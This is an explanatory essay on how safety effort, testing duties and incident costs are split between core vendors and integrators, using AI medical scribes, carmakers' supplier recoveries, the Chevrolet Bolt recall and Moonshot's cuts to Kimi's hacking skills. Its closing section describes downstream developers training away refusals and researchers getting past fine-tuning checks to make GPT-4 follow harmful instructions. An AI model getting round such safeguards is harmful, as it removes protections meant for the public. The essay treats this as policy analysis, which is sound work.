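# Which firm in a layered AI supply chain ends up investing in safety

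## How cars, phones and AI applications are divided between firms

An AI scribe is a program that records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note. The company that sells it usually starts with a general-purpose language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a large AI developer has trained. The company adapts the model to medicine, builds it into software for doctors, and sells that software to clinics and hospitals. Cars and phones are produced in a similar way, with one firm making the technology that determines how the product behaves and another turning it into something people buy. When the product hurts someone, it is often unclear which firm should have prevented it.

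Here, a core vendor is the firm that makes the technology that determines how a product behaves, and an integrator is the firm that builds that technology into a finished product and sells or runs it. In AI, the core vendor is a model provider. It may keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests through an interface, or it may publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download and run a model whose weights are published, which is called an open-weight model.

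### The tool that writes doctors' notes

The Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by a researcher who models AI regulation, works through this product. The model provider makes the training choices that determine what the model learns and from what material. It also runs general evaluation, which is testing not tied to one customer's use, builds safeguards such as filters against harmful requests, and writes the documentation buyers use to learn what the model can do.

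The application company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. It also carries out clinical validation, checking that the notes match what happened in the consultation. It arranges for a person to review the notes and watches for errors once the tool is in use. Neither firm can easily do the other's work, because the provider cannot foresee every clinical use and the application company will struggle to find weaknesses that came with the model.

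Clinical validation takes substantial work. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who work at the London scribe company Tortus AI, built a classification of errors, a procedure for comparing versions of their software, and a way of rating the harm an error could do. Fifty doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes for that study, according to *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026). The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences.

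*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app of this kind with at least four contributors: a model developer, the app's own developer, and two unrelated hospitals whose data the app's developer uses for fine-tuning. The hospital that buys the finished tool is another party, and its doctor sees the patient. The application company deals with the hospital, but the model provider may deal with neither the hospital nor the patient. If the application company reaches the model through an interface, only the provider can change the model. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a provider's update can break the application. The application company may then be unable to undo the damage without changing supplier. An open-weight model gives this control to the application company, which holds its own copy and can retrain it or leave it unchanged.

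One firm can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to application builders, and gives OpenAI as an example of a firm that both provides models and runs a chatbot on them. OpenAI is therefore both core vendor and integrator for ChatGPT, but only core vendor for another firm's scribe that runs on an OpenAI model.

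### Cars and phones

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, is a core vendor for much of the car industry. Its main product is a chip with software that interprets images from a car's cameras. Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, states that the company shipped about 35.7 million systems that year and works with more than 50 carmakers. It reaches most of them through tier-one suppliers, firms such as Valeo, Magna and ZF that sell complete systems or parts directly to carmakers. Mobileye's own supplier, STMicroelectronics, designs part of the chip and arranges its manufacture.

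The carmaker deals with the customer, while Mobileye controls the core of the driving system. Carmakers can still shape how the car drives by writing their own software on top of Mobileye's newer chips. They also test heavily before they commit. Mobileye reports that integration with a new carmaker takes roughly one to three years after the carmaker has chosen its system, and that a carmaker will generally not replace complex technology until it redesigns the model. Some carmakers prefer to avoid this division of work. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz develop their own systems, and in 2024 the Chinese brand Zeekr announced that it would use an in-house system instead of Mobileye's for much of the production of one model.

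The comparison between cars and AI is weakest on timing. A carmaker can spend years testing a chip whose design won't change, while a company that builds an application on a model it uses through an API may find that the provider has changed the model since the last test. This is only a difference of degree, because Mobileye also supplies software updates for some systems after launch.

An Android phone depends on four main parties. Google develops the operating system and publishes most of its source code. Chip makers such as Qualcomm, MediaTek and Unisoc supply processors and modems, and the code that runs them. A handset maker combines the two, usually with its own changes, and sells the phone. In some regions, handset makers also need a network operator's approval before they can release an update, according to Android Authority. Operators' engineers may join the testing beforehand, according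 to Android Central's *From Google to your phone*, because a bad update on thousands of phones could cripple a network.

The customer therefore deals with the handset maker and sometimes the operator, while Google controls changes to the core operating system and the chip maker controls changes to the chip's own code. Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2026) for March lists Google's own fixes separately from those for the chip makers' components, and the chip makers rate the severity of their own faults. Eight of the 15 Qualcomm faults listed are in code that Qualcomm does not publish. Google notifies its partners at least a month before the bulletin appears. The handset maker is then responsible for including the fixes and setting the date that shows the owner how recent the phone's protection is.

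A handset maker has more power over Android than most application companies have over a model, because it has the source code and can rewrite it. Even an open-weight model gives an application company somewhat less control than that. Engineers can often trace a software fault to particular lines, but Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, in which nobody can easily separate what each contributor put in. This makes it harder to determine which firm is responsible for a fault.

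### Three answers to one question

"Who invests in safety?" can mean at least three things.

- Safety effort is what a firm spends, in money, time or forgone performance, to make harm less likely or less severe. A firm that delays a launch to fix a defect is making a safety effort even if no invoice records it.
- Testing responsibility is the duty to show that a part, or the whole product, is safe enough for its use.
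- Incident ownership is the duty to investigate, report, repair and pay when something goes wrong.

Often these do not all fall to the same firm. One of the consultations that Fox and colleagues ran through the scribes took place by telephone. The clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The resulting note still had a physical-examination section describing the rash. No real patient was involved, but suppose a hospital in England had filed such a note and a second doctor had relied on it.

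Either firm might have been able to make this error less likely. Perhaps the model provider could have trained a model less prone to it, or the application company could have added a check that removes examination findings from telephone consultations, which seems much cheaper.

Responsibility for testing is divided separately. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the supplier of the scribe must produce a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe, to the DCB0129 standard. The hospital must produce its own safety case under a companion standard, DCB0160, make sure that users review and approve what the tool writes, and monitor the tool with data that it collects independently of the manufacturer. These duties do not fall directly on a model provider that is not also the supplier.

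Responsibility for incidents is also split. If the scribe counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must report serious incidents to the UK medicines and devices regulator, but another party may have to pay. NHS England warns that liability may default to the NHS trust, the public body that runs the hospital, if nobody can establish which party is liable or the supplier lacks sufficient cover. So the firm best placed to prevent the error, the organisations that had to test for it, the manufacturer that reports it and the trust that pays for it could all be different.

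Fox and colleagues describe the clinician's signature as the reassurance offered for these products, and they found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. That rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. On a sample of the same material, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors counted as real from 9.3% to 79.0%. The auditors could not get a version number for any of the three products, so an outsider who saw the rash error disappear a month later would have trouble telling whether the model provider or the application company had fixed it.

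The car industry has the same kind of separation. STMicroelectronics is responsible for quality control and for the testing and manufacturing procedures for Mobileye's chips, while Mobileye remains liable for failures caused by defective design.

### Why a firm spends anything on safety

The simplest reason the division between firms can change safety effort is expected loss, the chance of a failure multiplied by what it would cost the firm. Suppose a $2 million test programme would cut the chance of a $100 million recall from 5% to 2%. A firm that would bear the whole cost of the recall would save an expected $3 million, so it gains by running the tests. If a contract leaves the firm with only half the cost, its expected saving falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the tests cost, even though the technology is the same and the tests would still save the two firms an expected $3 million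 together.

Regulation is a second reason for a firm to invest in safety. Carmakers need approval before they can sell a vehicle in the European Union, and in the United States the federal road-safety agency sets standards and oversees recalls. A third reason is reputation, which Mobileye treats as a separate risk because publicity about a claim could reduce demand for cars with its technology. Mobileye also warns that it could face lawsuits over collisions that its products did not cause.

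Safety can also help a firm sell its products or charge more for them. Independent programmes publish safety ratings for new cars, and Mobileye credits them with creating a "market for safety" in which carmakers exceed legal requirements to win the highest rating. Mobileye has an interest in this claim, since higher standards sell more of its chips, but the mechanism is straightforward. It works only if buyers can tell a safer product from a less safe one.

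All of this concerns what a firm does before anything goes wrong. Failure costs come afterwards and include recalls, warranty repairs, damages and legal fees. Mobileye lists most of these among its risks and adds that carmakers have held it responsible for some or all of the cost of repairing or replacing defective products. A firm that pays $100 million for a recall may have spent almost nothing on preventing safety problems.

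The prospect of paying for harm gives a firm a reason to prevent it only if the firm sees the cost coming, expects to bear it rather than pass it to a supplier, customer or insurer, and can do something about the cause. The NHS trust in the example only partly meets the last condition. It can train its doctors to read notes more carefully or buy a different scribe, but it cannot retrain the model.

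Failure costs are much easier to see from outside than prevention costs. Recalls are public, and companies set aside reserves for warranty claims. Prevention is often mixed up with ordinary product development. Mobileye, for example, sells the accuracy of a system that brakes for pedestrians, and that accuracy also keeps pedestrians alive, so it is hard to say how much of the engineering behind it counts as safety effort. Warranty costs therefore show who paid for a fault, but they are weak evidence about who worked to avoid it.

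### Three views of where safety effort ends up

One view is that the integrator ends up investing in safety, because it chooses how the technology will be used and faces the customer when something goes wrong. Another is that the core vendor plays the main role, because only it can change the technology at the source and, in AI, because many products depend on a few models. A third is that the firms free-ride on each other, with both spending less on safety because each expects the other to make up the difference.

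## The view that the firm selling the finished product carries safety

The argument for the integrator starts with its knowledge of how the whole product works and is used. A battery or chip maker sells one part for many products and may never learn how all of them behave in use. A carmaker chooses the rest of the car, including the brakes and the software, and writes the instructions to the driver. Likewise, a company that sells an AI scribe can find out which of its customers' clinics see patients by telephone and test the scribe's notes on those consultations.

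The integrator also has more to lose. *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains* (Chao, 2007) cites studies of American car recalls which found that indirect costs, such as lost goodwill and a lower company value, are much larger than the cost of the repairs. Most of that damage presumably falls on the carmaker, since few drivers could name the maker of their airbag inflator. The carmaker also faces a recall whichever part fails, while a supplier loses money only when its own part fails, and often not even then.

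If this is right, we would expect carmakers to pay for most failures, including many that began with another firm, and the accounts of American firms suggest that they do.

### Who pays when a car breaks down

When a car develops a fault under warranty, a dealer repairs it and sends a claim to the carmaker. After paying, the carmaker decides whether to seek the money from the tier-one supplier that provided the part. According to the *U.S. Auto OEM & Supplier Warranty Update* (2023) from Warranty Week, a trade newsletter that compiles warranty costs from company accounts, carmakers do not always try when there are only a few failures, or even a few hundred. If they do, the supplier may accept the claim, reply that the part works and the carmaker fitted it badly, or blame a component from one of its own suppliers, which starts the same dispute between those two firms.

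So the carmaker pays unless it can get another firm to. Warranty Week's *Supplier Recovery Estimates* (2019) covers 50 US-based vehicle makers and 120 suppliers. In each quarter from 2003 to 2018, the vehicle makers paid 83% to 90% of net claims (claims minus supplier reimbursements). Suppliers paid the remaining 10% to 17%, although they made an average of 37% of the two groups' combined sales. A later update puts the suppliers' share at about 12% at the start of 2023.

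Nobody should expect suppliers to pay the full 37%, because dealers often replace parts that work, and carmakers sometimes pay for repairs outside the warranty to keep a customer happy. State laws can also require carmakers to pay dealers more for parts than the supplier charged. Some people in the industry think 20% would be fair, and others say 30%. Still, it is hard to believe that suppliers cause only a tenth of the problems. Chao cites a 2002 report in which Ford attributed 76% of its quality problems to tier-one suppliers.

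The word "net" may also be wrong for at least one large carmaker. General Motors' 2023 accounts list warranty payments and supplier recoveries on separate lines. If Warranty Week took the payments line, its figure for carmakers is too high, though probably not by much in an ordinary year. In 2022, GM paid out $4.1 billion and booked $261 million in supplier recoveries, about 6% of what it paid out.

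The most recent totals are similarly lopsided. Warranty Week's *U.S. Passenger Vehicle Warranty Expenses* (2026) reports $13.4 billion in 2025 claims for US-based makers of cars and other small vehicles, of which Ford, GM and Tesla account for $12.8 billion. Parts suppliers paid $2.18 billion, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Parts & Powertrain Warranty Expenses* (2026). These two totals can't be used to update the older percentages, because the older figures include makers of heavy trucks and the $13.4 billion does not.

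The sample leaves out the American factories of Toyota, Honda, Hyundai, BMW and Volkswagen, along with Chrysler and Jeep, which have a European parent. It also leaves out Bosch, Magna and Autoliv, all important suppliers. But it includes GM and Ford with their worldwide sales.

The supplier group is also an odd mixture. Cummins is by far its largest member and paid $730 million in claims in 2025. Truck operators often buy an engine separately from the truck, so Cummins gives its own warranty and receives claims directly. O'Reilly, a chain of parts shops, is second. Standard Motor Products distributes replacement parts, Wabtec makes rail brakes and locomotives, and Brunswick makes boat engines. These five firms paid about 60% of the supplier total, and much of that money was probably not for parts that a carmaker bought and fitted. Aptiv, which makes vehicle electronics and is closer to what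 a core vendor does, paid $62 million.

From 2003 to 2025, makers of cars and small vehicles paid 2.56% of their sales in warranty claims. Makers of engines and other powertrain parts, who often sell to the final customer, paid 0.91%, and other parts suppliers paid 0.46%. Firms that deal with the customer seem to pay more, which is consistent with the argument for the integrator. But engines may simply be expensive to repair, so the comparison is only suggestive.

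### How carmakers pass the cost back

Carmakers have spent years trying to change these shares. When a carmaker reclaims warranty or recall costs from the supplier of a faulty part, this is called supplier recovery, and the purchase contract determines how easy it is. Under the traditional terms, according to the advisory firm Stout, the supplier promises that its part has no defects in material, workmanship or design and is fit for the carmaker's intended use. To collect, the carmaker must prove that the part was defective and that the defect caused the failure. It then typically asks for all of its costs, sometimes including overheads and the cost of the investigation.

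Many carmakers have also added clauses that let them charge a supplier a percentage of routine warranty costs, set by a formula, without having to show that the part was defective. *Warranty and Pricing Disputes Between Suppliers and OEMs*, by Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises suppliers, calls these clauses "ordinary warranty terms". Stout describes programmes in which the percentage depends on how much of the design the supplier was responsible for, and the carmaker usually makes the final decision on the amount.

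In a recall, by contrast, the carmaker usually still has to show that the supplier broke its promises, though in practice the supplier may have to prove that it kept them. The carmaker often seeks 100% of the cost, which can easily reach nine figures. It can deduct the money from what it owes the supplier, or withhold new orders until the supplier gives in. Suppliers rarely sue their customers. Both accounts take the supplier's side, so they may exaggerate how harshly carmakers behave, but neither firm would gain much by inventing the clauses.

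A formula gives the supplier some reason to improve its part, because fewer failures mean a smaller bill. But it can also charge the wrong firm. In an example from Foley & Lardner, a defect in one component makes a second component wear out early. Dealers replace the second component, so its maker gets the claims. If strengthening the second component prevents further failures, the carmaker may take that as proof that the second component was at fault. The fix still makes the driver safer, but the maker of the first component learns nothing about its defect.

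Purchase terms also affect testing. One of the defences Stout lists is that only development work on the whole vehicle could have revealed the failure. Foley & Lardner advise suppliers to record, from the start of engineering, where their duty to test ends for the component, the system and the vehicle. A supplier that follows this advice may well test its part carefully, but it also has a reason to define its testing duty narrowly.

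### The Chevrolet Bolt recall

The best-known recent case of a manufacturer recovering recall costs from a supplier is GM's recall of the electric Chevrolet Bolt. In July 2021, General Motors recalled cars from model years 2017 to 2019 because two manufacturing defects in the same LG Energy Solution battery cell could start a fire. GM then studied the supplier's manufacturing processes, took battery packs apart and concluded that other Bolts could have the defects too. In August it extended the recall to every model year up to 2022, about 142,000 vehicles in all. GM also urged owners to park outside, away from their homes, as IndustryWeek's *LG to Reimburse GM $1.9 Billion Over Chevy Bolt Recall* (2021) reported.

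That October, General Motors (2021) announced that LG Electronics would reimburse it. GM expected to recover $1.9 billion of $2.0 billion in charges, so the core vendor would bear 95% of the cost. Two LG companies shared the bill, according to Transport Topics' *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs*.

Warranty Week's 2026 report on suppliers gives a larger figure, stating that GM recovered $2.7 billion from LG, about 90% of the cost. The difference seems to come from a misreading. Warranty Week's *Nine-Month U.S. Auto Warranty Expenses* (2023) quotes GM's accounts as recording "a charge to supplier recoveries of $792 million" and treats this as a further payment from LG on top of the $1.9 billion, which brings the total to $2.7 billion.

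But a charge against recoveries reduces the amount recovered. The Columbian's *GM raises full year profit guidance on strong first half earnings* (2023) reported that GM was now covering some of the $1.9 billion that LG agreed to pay. This matches GM's accounts, where supplier recoveries normally lower warranty expense but raised it by $733 million that quarter.

By the end of 2023, GM had set aside $2.6 billion in total and recognised $1.6 billion, or about 62% of that amount, as due from LG. Subtracting $792 million from $1.9 billion leaves only $1.1 billion, so GM presumably booked other recoveries from LG as the bill grew. GM's own share had risen from roughly $0.1 billion to $1 billion.

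General Motors' *GM releases 2023 second-quarter results and raises full-year earnings guidance* (2023) connects the charge to GM's decision to do more for Bolt owners than a normal recall would. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), GM's finance chief pointed to trade-ins and loaner cars. This fits the argument for the integrator quite well, because GM paid extra to look after customers who knew the car as a Chevrolet.

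GM also expected the new agreements with LG to lower its battery costs. The two companies jointly own battery plants, and the same negotiations settled other matters from that venture. GM may therefore have recovered some of what it gave up through cheaper batteries. LG probably bore more than half of the recall's cost, but outsiders cannot work out the exact share.

### What cost sharing does to effort

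All of these payments came after the fires, but safety depends on whether a firm that expects to pay will work harder beforehand. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) studies this question with a mathematical model. Chao's thesis contains an earlier version of the study.

In the model, a manufacturer makes one component of a product and buys the other from a supplier. Either component may have a design fault, and a single failure leads to a recall of every unit. Each firm can spend money to lower the failure rate of its own component, but neither can observe how much the other spends. Let λm and λs be the failure rates of the manufacturer's and the supplier's components over the life of the product, and let Λ be their sum. The chance of a recall is then 1 − e^(−Λ), and the chance that the supplier's component caused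 a given recall is λs/Λ.

Suppose a recall would cost $100 million and both failure rates are 0.5. The chance of a recall is then about 63%. If the supplier halves its rate to 0.25, that chance falls to about 53%, saving the two firms a combined $10.4 million on average. How much of the saving goes to the supplier depends on the contract.

| Who pays for the recall | What the supplier saves by halving its failure rate |
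|---|---|
| The manufacturer pays everything | Nothing |
| Each firm pays half | $5.2 million |
| The firm at fault pays everything | $14.0 million |

If the manufacturer pays the whole cost of a recall, the supplier makes no effort to prevent one. The manufacturer still makes too little effort itself, because work on its own component is worth less when the supplier's component is likely to cause a recall anyway.

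A fixed split also leads both firms to spend too little, as in the earlier example of the $2 million test programme.

Charging the firm at fault has the opposite problem, because it leads both firms to overinvest. When the supplier improves its component, it prevents some recalls and becomes less likely to be at fault in those that still happen. In the example, the improvement raises the manufacturer's expected bill by $3.6 million. The supplier would therefore spend up to $14.0 million on an improvement worth only $10.4 million to the two firms together. The manufacturer has the same incentive to overspend.

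Chao and his co-authors propose two contracts that avoid these problems. Both use root-cause analysis, an investigation that establishes which component failed and why.

Under the selective contract, the firms investigate only failures that occur before an agreed date. The firm at fault pays the whole cost of an early failure, and the firms split the cost of a later one at a fixed rate. The early rule encourages too much effort and the late rule too little, so the right date balances the two. If investigation is free, that date falls at a fraction −ln(1 − Λe^(−Λ))/Λ of the product's life, where Λ is now the combined failure rate when both firms make the ideal effort. The firms should therefore investigate failures in the first 46% of the product's life if Λ is 1, and in the first 95% if Λ is 0.1. When failures are rare, charging the firm at fault nearly every time is close to ideal.

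The partial contract requires an investigation after every recall, but neither firm ever pays the full cost. The supplier pays a larger share if its component failed and a smaller one if the manufacturer's did. This can help if the supplier is small. In 2003, Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 vehicles to replace ignition coils from Bremi, at a cost of $83 million. Bremi, with annual revenue of around $40 million, could hardly have paid the whole bill.

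Either contract can in principle produce the ideal effort from both firms, and the selective one is cheaper because it needs fewer investigations. Chao compared the contracts numerically across 17,280 combinations of costs and failure rates, assuming that the manufacturer chose the best terms for itself. Total costs were on average 0.39% above the ideal under the selective contract, 0.76% above it under a simple fixed split, and 37% above it under the partial contract. Much of the 37% gap probably comes from the assumed cost of an investigation, which ranged from zero to the cost of the recall itself.

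The ranking changes if the aim is to have fewer failures. Compared with the failure rate that is best for the two firms' combined profit, the rate was 8.45% lower under the partial contract, 3.1% higher under the selective contract and 6.4% higher under the fixed split. If a victim loses more from an injury than either firm does, the public may be better off with what would be overinvestment in the model.

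These results suggest that the carmakers' formulas work better than they first appear to. A crude split costs the firms little on average, and a supplier that pays part of the bill has a reason to prevent failures. But a fixed split does badly in some cases, and in the worst one it left the failure rate at more than three times the ideal.

In the model, the manufacturer has to offer a higher price for the component before the supplier will agree to share recall costs. The warranty shares therefore call for some caution, because a supplier that pays more of the warranty bill may get much of the money back through its prices, even though the contract still changes how hard the supplier works.

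Both contracts depend on the investigation always identifying the right component, which is a large assumption that may not hold in practice. In 2007, Lenovo recalled 205,000 laptop batteries made by Sanyo because they could overheat. Customers received replacements before either company knew the cause. The companies investigated in detail only after Lenovo wanted Sanyo to share the $17 million cost, and perhaps nobody would have investigated without the prospect of recovering money.

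### Paying for failures and preventing them

The evidence from cars strongly supports the claim that the integrator pays first and usually pays most. It gives much less support to the claim that the integrator does most to prevent harm, since a carmaker's share of warranty payments can rise because it did a worse job. In Warranty Week's data, the carmakers' share of the money set aside for warranties exceeded their share of sales by the widest margin in 2014, mainly because GM was setting aside billions for faulty ignition switches, one of its worst safety failures.

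Some changes in warranty costs are unrelated to failures. When Ford explained a jump in its warranty costs in 2023, it attributed roughly a quarter of the $1.2 billion to inflation. Warranties also cover parts that don't affect safety, such as radios, along with parts that do, such as brakes.

The carmakers' success in pushing costs back also depended on conditions that an AI application company may not have. GM could take a battery pack apart and find the defect, but it is much harder to find out whether a wrong sentence in a clinical note came from the model or from the scribe company's own changes. Carmakers also write the purchase terms and can threaten to switch suppliers, whereas a small company that builds on a leading model will usually have to accept the provider's terms, which may cap what the provider owes. The law may hold the provider responsible in other ways, but the contract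 alone could leave the application company with nearly the whole loss.

Making the application company pay for everything may not make even that company careful enough. In the recall model, this arrangement leads the supplier to make no effort and the integrator to make too little. A model provider has reasons to care about safety that the supplier in the recall model lacks, including its reputation and, for a firm like OpenAI, its own chatbot to sell. If those reasons are weak, this arrangement will not make up for that.

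## The view that the firm making the core technology carries safety

Only the model provider decides how a model is trained, so some safeguards have to come from it. A safeguard built into a model also costs little per product when thousands of products use that model, and a regulator can watch a few model providers far more easily than thousands of application companies.

### Removing hacking material from a model

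In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, gave a clear example of safety effort that only a core vendor could make. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

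Moonshot then measured the effect with a test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code the model chose. Moonshot tested the released model and a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

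| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

Some customers would have wanted the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up, so giving them up counts as safety effort. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including neglected old systems. Ordinary coding doesn't seem to have suffered much. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, although that score alone cannot show whether giving up the points weakened the model's coding.

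No application company could have done this, since training is over by the time it gets the model. It could block hacking requests in its own product, but an attacker would download the weights and avoid the product. Moonshot also loses some influence once it releases the weights, so a provider's best chance to reduce the risk of misuse is before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that a developer whose files are widely distributed is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than one that runs the model as a service. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

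The cuts did not make the model weak at hacking, since they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points its score would otherwise have gained from K3 to K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Moonshot's figures, the uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model, but the released version did not. An attacker probably gains little from K3.1 Pro that another free model doesn't already offer, so the cuts had a real but modest benefit.

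### One safeguard for a thousand products

Suppose a safeguard costs a model provider $10 million, or $10,000 for each of the 1,000 companies that build applications on the model. If each company instead built a version for its own product at $50,000, they would spend $50 million in total. The provider's safeguard is cheaper as long as more than 200 of the companies need it.

Many of the companies would not build their own safeguard at all. Suppose it would cost each integrator $50,000 and prevent an expected $30,000 in losses. None of them would build it, yet a single safeguard upstream would prevent $30 million in losses for $10 million.

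The same arithmetic applies to cars. At Mobileye's 2025 volume, a $10 million improvement to its technology would cost about 28 cents per system. Mobileye's systems all help people drive, so most carmakers would want the same improvement. But a general-purpose model may be part of a medical scribe, a shopping assistant and a tool for auditing software, and a safeguard that matters to one of these may be useless to the others. If only 100 of the 1,000 companies in the example needed the safeguard, building their own would be cheaper.

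Forgone performance is a different kind of cost because it grows with the number of products. If the safeguard also made the model refuse some legitimate requests, at a cost of $20,000 to each company, the total would be $20 million and the whole gain would disappear. Removing hacking material would take little useful performance from most products, since a scribe doesn't need to hack, but a company that sells security audits would lose capability it needs.

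The largest gap in the argument is that, as in the earlier recall example, the firm that pays for prevention may not receive the gain. A provider that bears only a fifth of the losses would spend $10 million to save itself $6 million. It could try to recover the cost by charging each customer $10,000 more. Customers would still benefit at that price, but they would have to know about the safeguard and believe that it works. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to want core vendors to do this work, but a weaker reason to expect that they will.

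### Watching a few firms instead of thousands

Governments can supply some of the missing incentive, and they have mostly started with model providers, which already have duties under the EU's AI Act. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider this a sensible starting point because the developers of large models generally have the money and technical means to reduce risks. In the paper, "downstream developer" means anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another firm's model, which includes many integrators but not those that use a model unmodified.

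There are many downstream developers. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues expect that a regulator would struggle to enforce rules on all such firms. Small companies might decide that nobody will check on them, or leave the market because compliance costs too much. There may also be too few experts to write and review good safety cases for so many firms.

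Model providers are few enough for governments to test their products one by one, but nobody could give the same attention to every application built on a model such as Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, measured how far K3 could get in developing working attacks and found it stronger than the best open-weight model of June 2026. The UK institute also tested K3, and had earlier estimated that open models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months.

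The industry's many applications also rely on a small number of model developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents, products that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or updating sales records, with limited supervision. Almost all run on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions come from Chinese developers, which use their own models.

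In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer says that a fault in one model could spread to hundreds of agents, but that agents' dependence on shared models also creates opportunities for evaluation and monitoring. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose between models from different providers, so some integrators can limit their exposure by switching from a faulty model once somebody has noticed the fault.

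### What the makers of AI agents disclose

If core vendors carried safety, we might expect firms that train their own models to publish more evidence of safety work than firms that build on other firms' models. The index somewhat supports this, though less than it first appears to.

The researchers used AI research tools to list 95 candidate systems, then checked them against fixed criteria as of 31 December 2025. An agent had to be able to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, change things outside the conversation, and handle varied work. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills. The product or its developer had to be prominent, for example with at least 10,000 searches or a company value of at least $1 billion. The 30 agents that passed were 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 tools for automating business tasks. The sample contains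 no AI scribes because the criteria excluded products made for a single field.

Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They used only public material and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing the risks the developer examined and what its tests found. These were ChatGPT Agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had especially high levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four had any published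 safety evaluation of the agent itself.

All four come from firms that train their own models. According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run their agents on models they developed. Claude Code is a slightly loose fit, because its entry in the index refers to the system card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents.

But each of these firms is also the integrator for its own agent, so it has the integrator's reasons for caution too. According to the paper, OpenAI controls everything from the model to the final product, which lets it coordinate safety in a way that most makers of chat agents cannot. We can learn little from these system cards about how hard OpenAI works to make its models safe inside another firm's product.

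Companies that train models do not reliably publish safety documents either. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, although Chinese developers run their own models. OpenAI's AgentKit, a tool customers use to build agents, is in the index but has no system card of its own. The pattern may have more to do with three large American companies under heavy public scrutiny than with core vendors in general.

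Above all, a company's disclosures may not reflect how much effort it puts into safety. A company that sells to banks may run extensive tests and show the results only to its customers, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed such internal work. A long system card can also describe tests that changed nothing about the product. In the index, Moonshot tied for the least safety information of any developer, with one of eight fields filled in. Ten months after the index's cut-off date, it gave up part of its new model's hacking ability and published the comparison. Moonshot may have changed in the meantime, but its blank fields in 2025 would have been a poor guide to its later behavior.

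### How an integrator can undo a safeguard

A safeguard built upstream protects people only if it survives later changes to the model. For example, a provider may train a model to refuse to help with chemical weapons, but a downstream developer may be able to train that refusal away. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training refusals away cost relatively little and left most of the model's abilities intact.

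Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, and can inspect the training examples. In one experiment that the paper describes, researchers got past such checks and fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training of both open and closed models. A scribe company that fine-tunes a model on medical conversations could therefore accidentally damage a safeguard, and might never test for it.

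Modifications can also add dangerous abilities. Williams and colleagues cite work on techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model new tools. Most of these techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anyone with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can presumably train it on the security material that Moonshot left out. Omitting that material makes an attacker's work harder and more expensive but can't prevent it.

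Handset makers also modify Android, and their changes may introduce security faults. But Google can set update requirements for handset makers, while a provider that has published its model's weights has little practical control over the copies.

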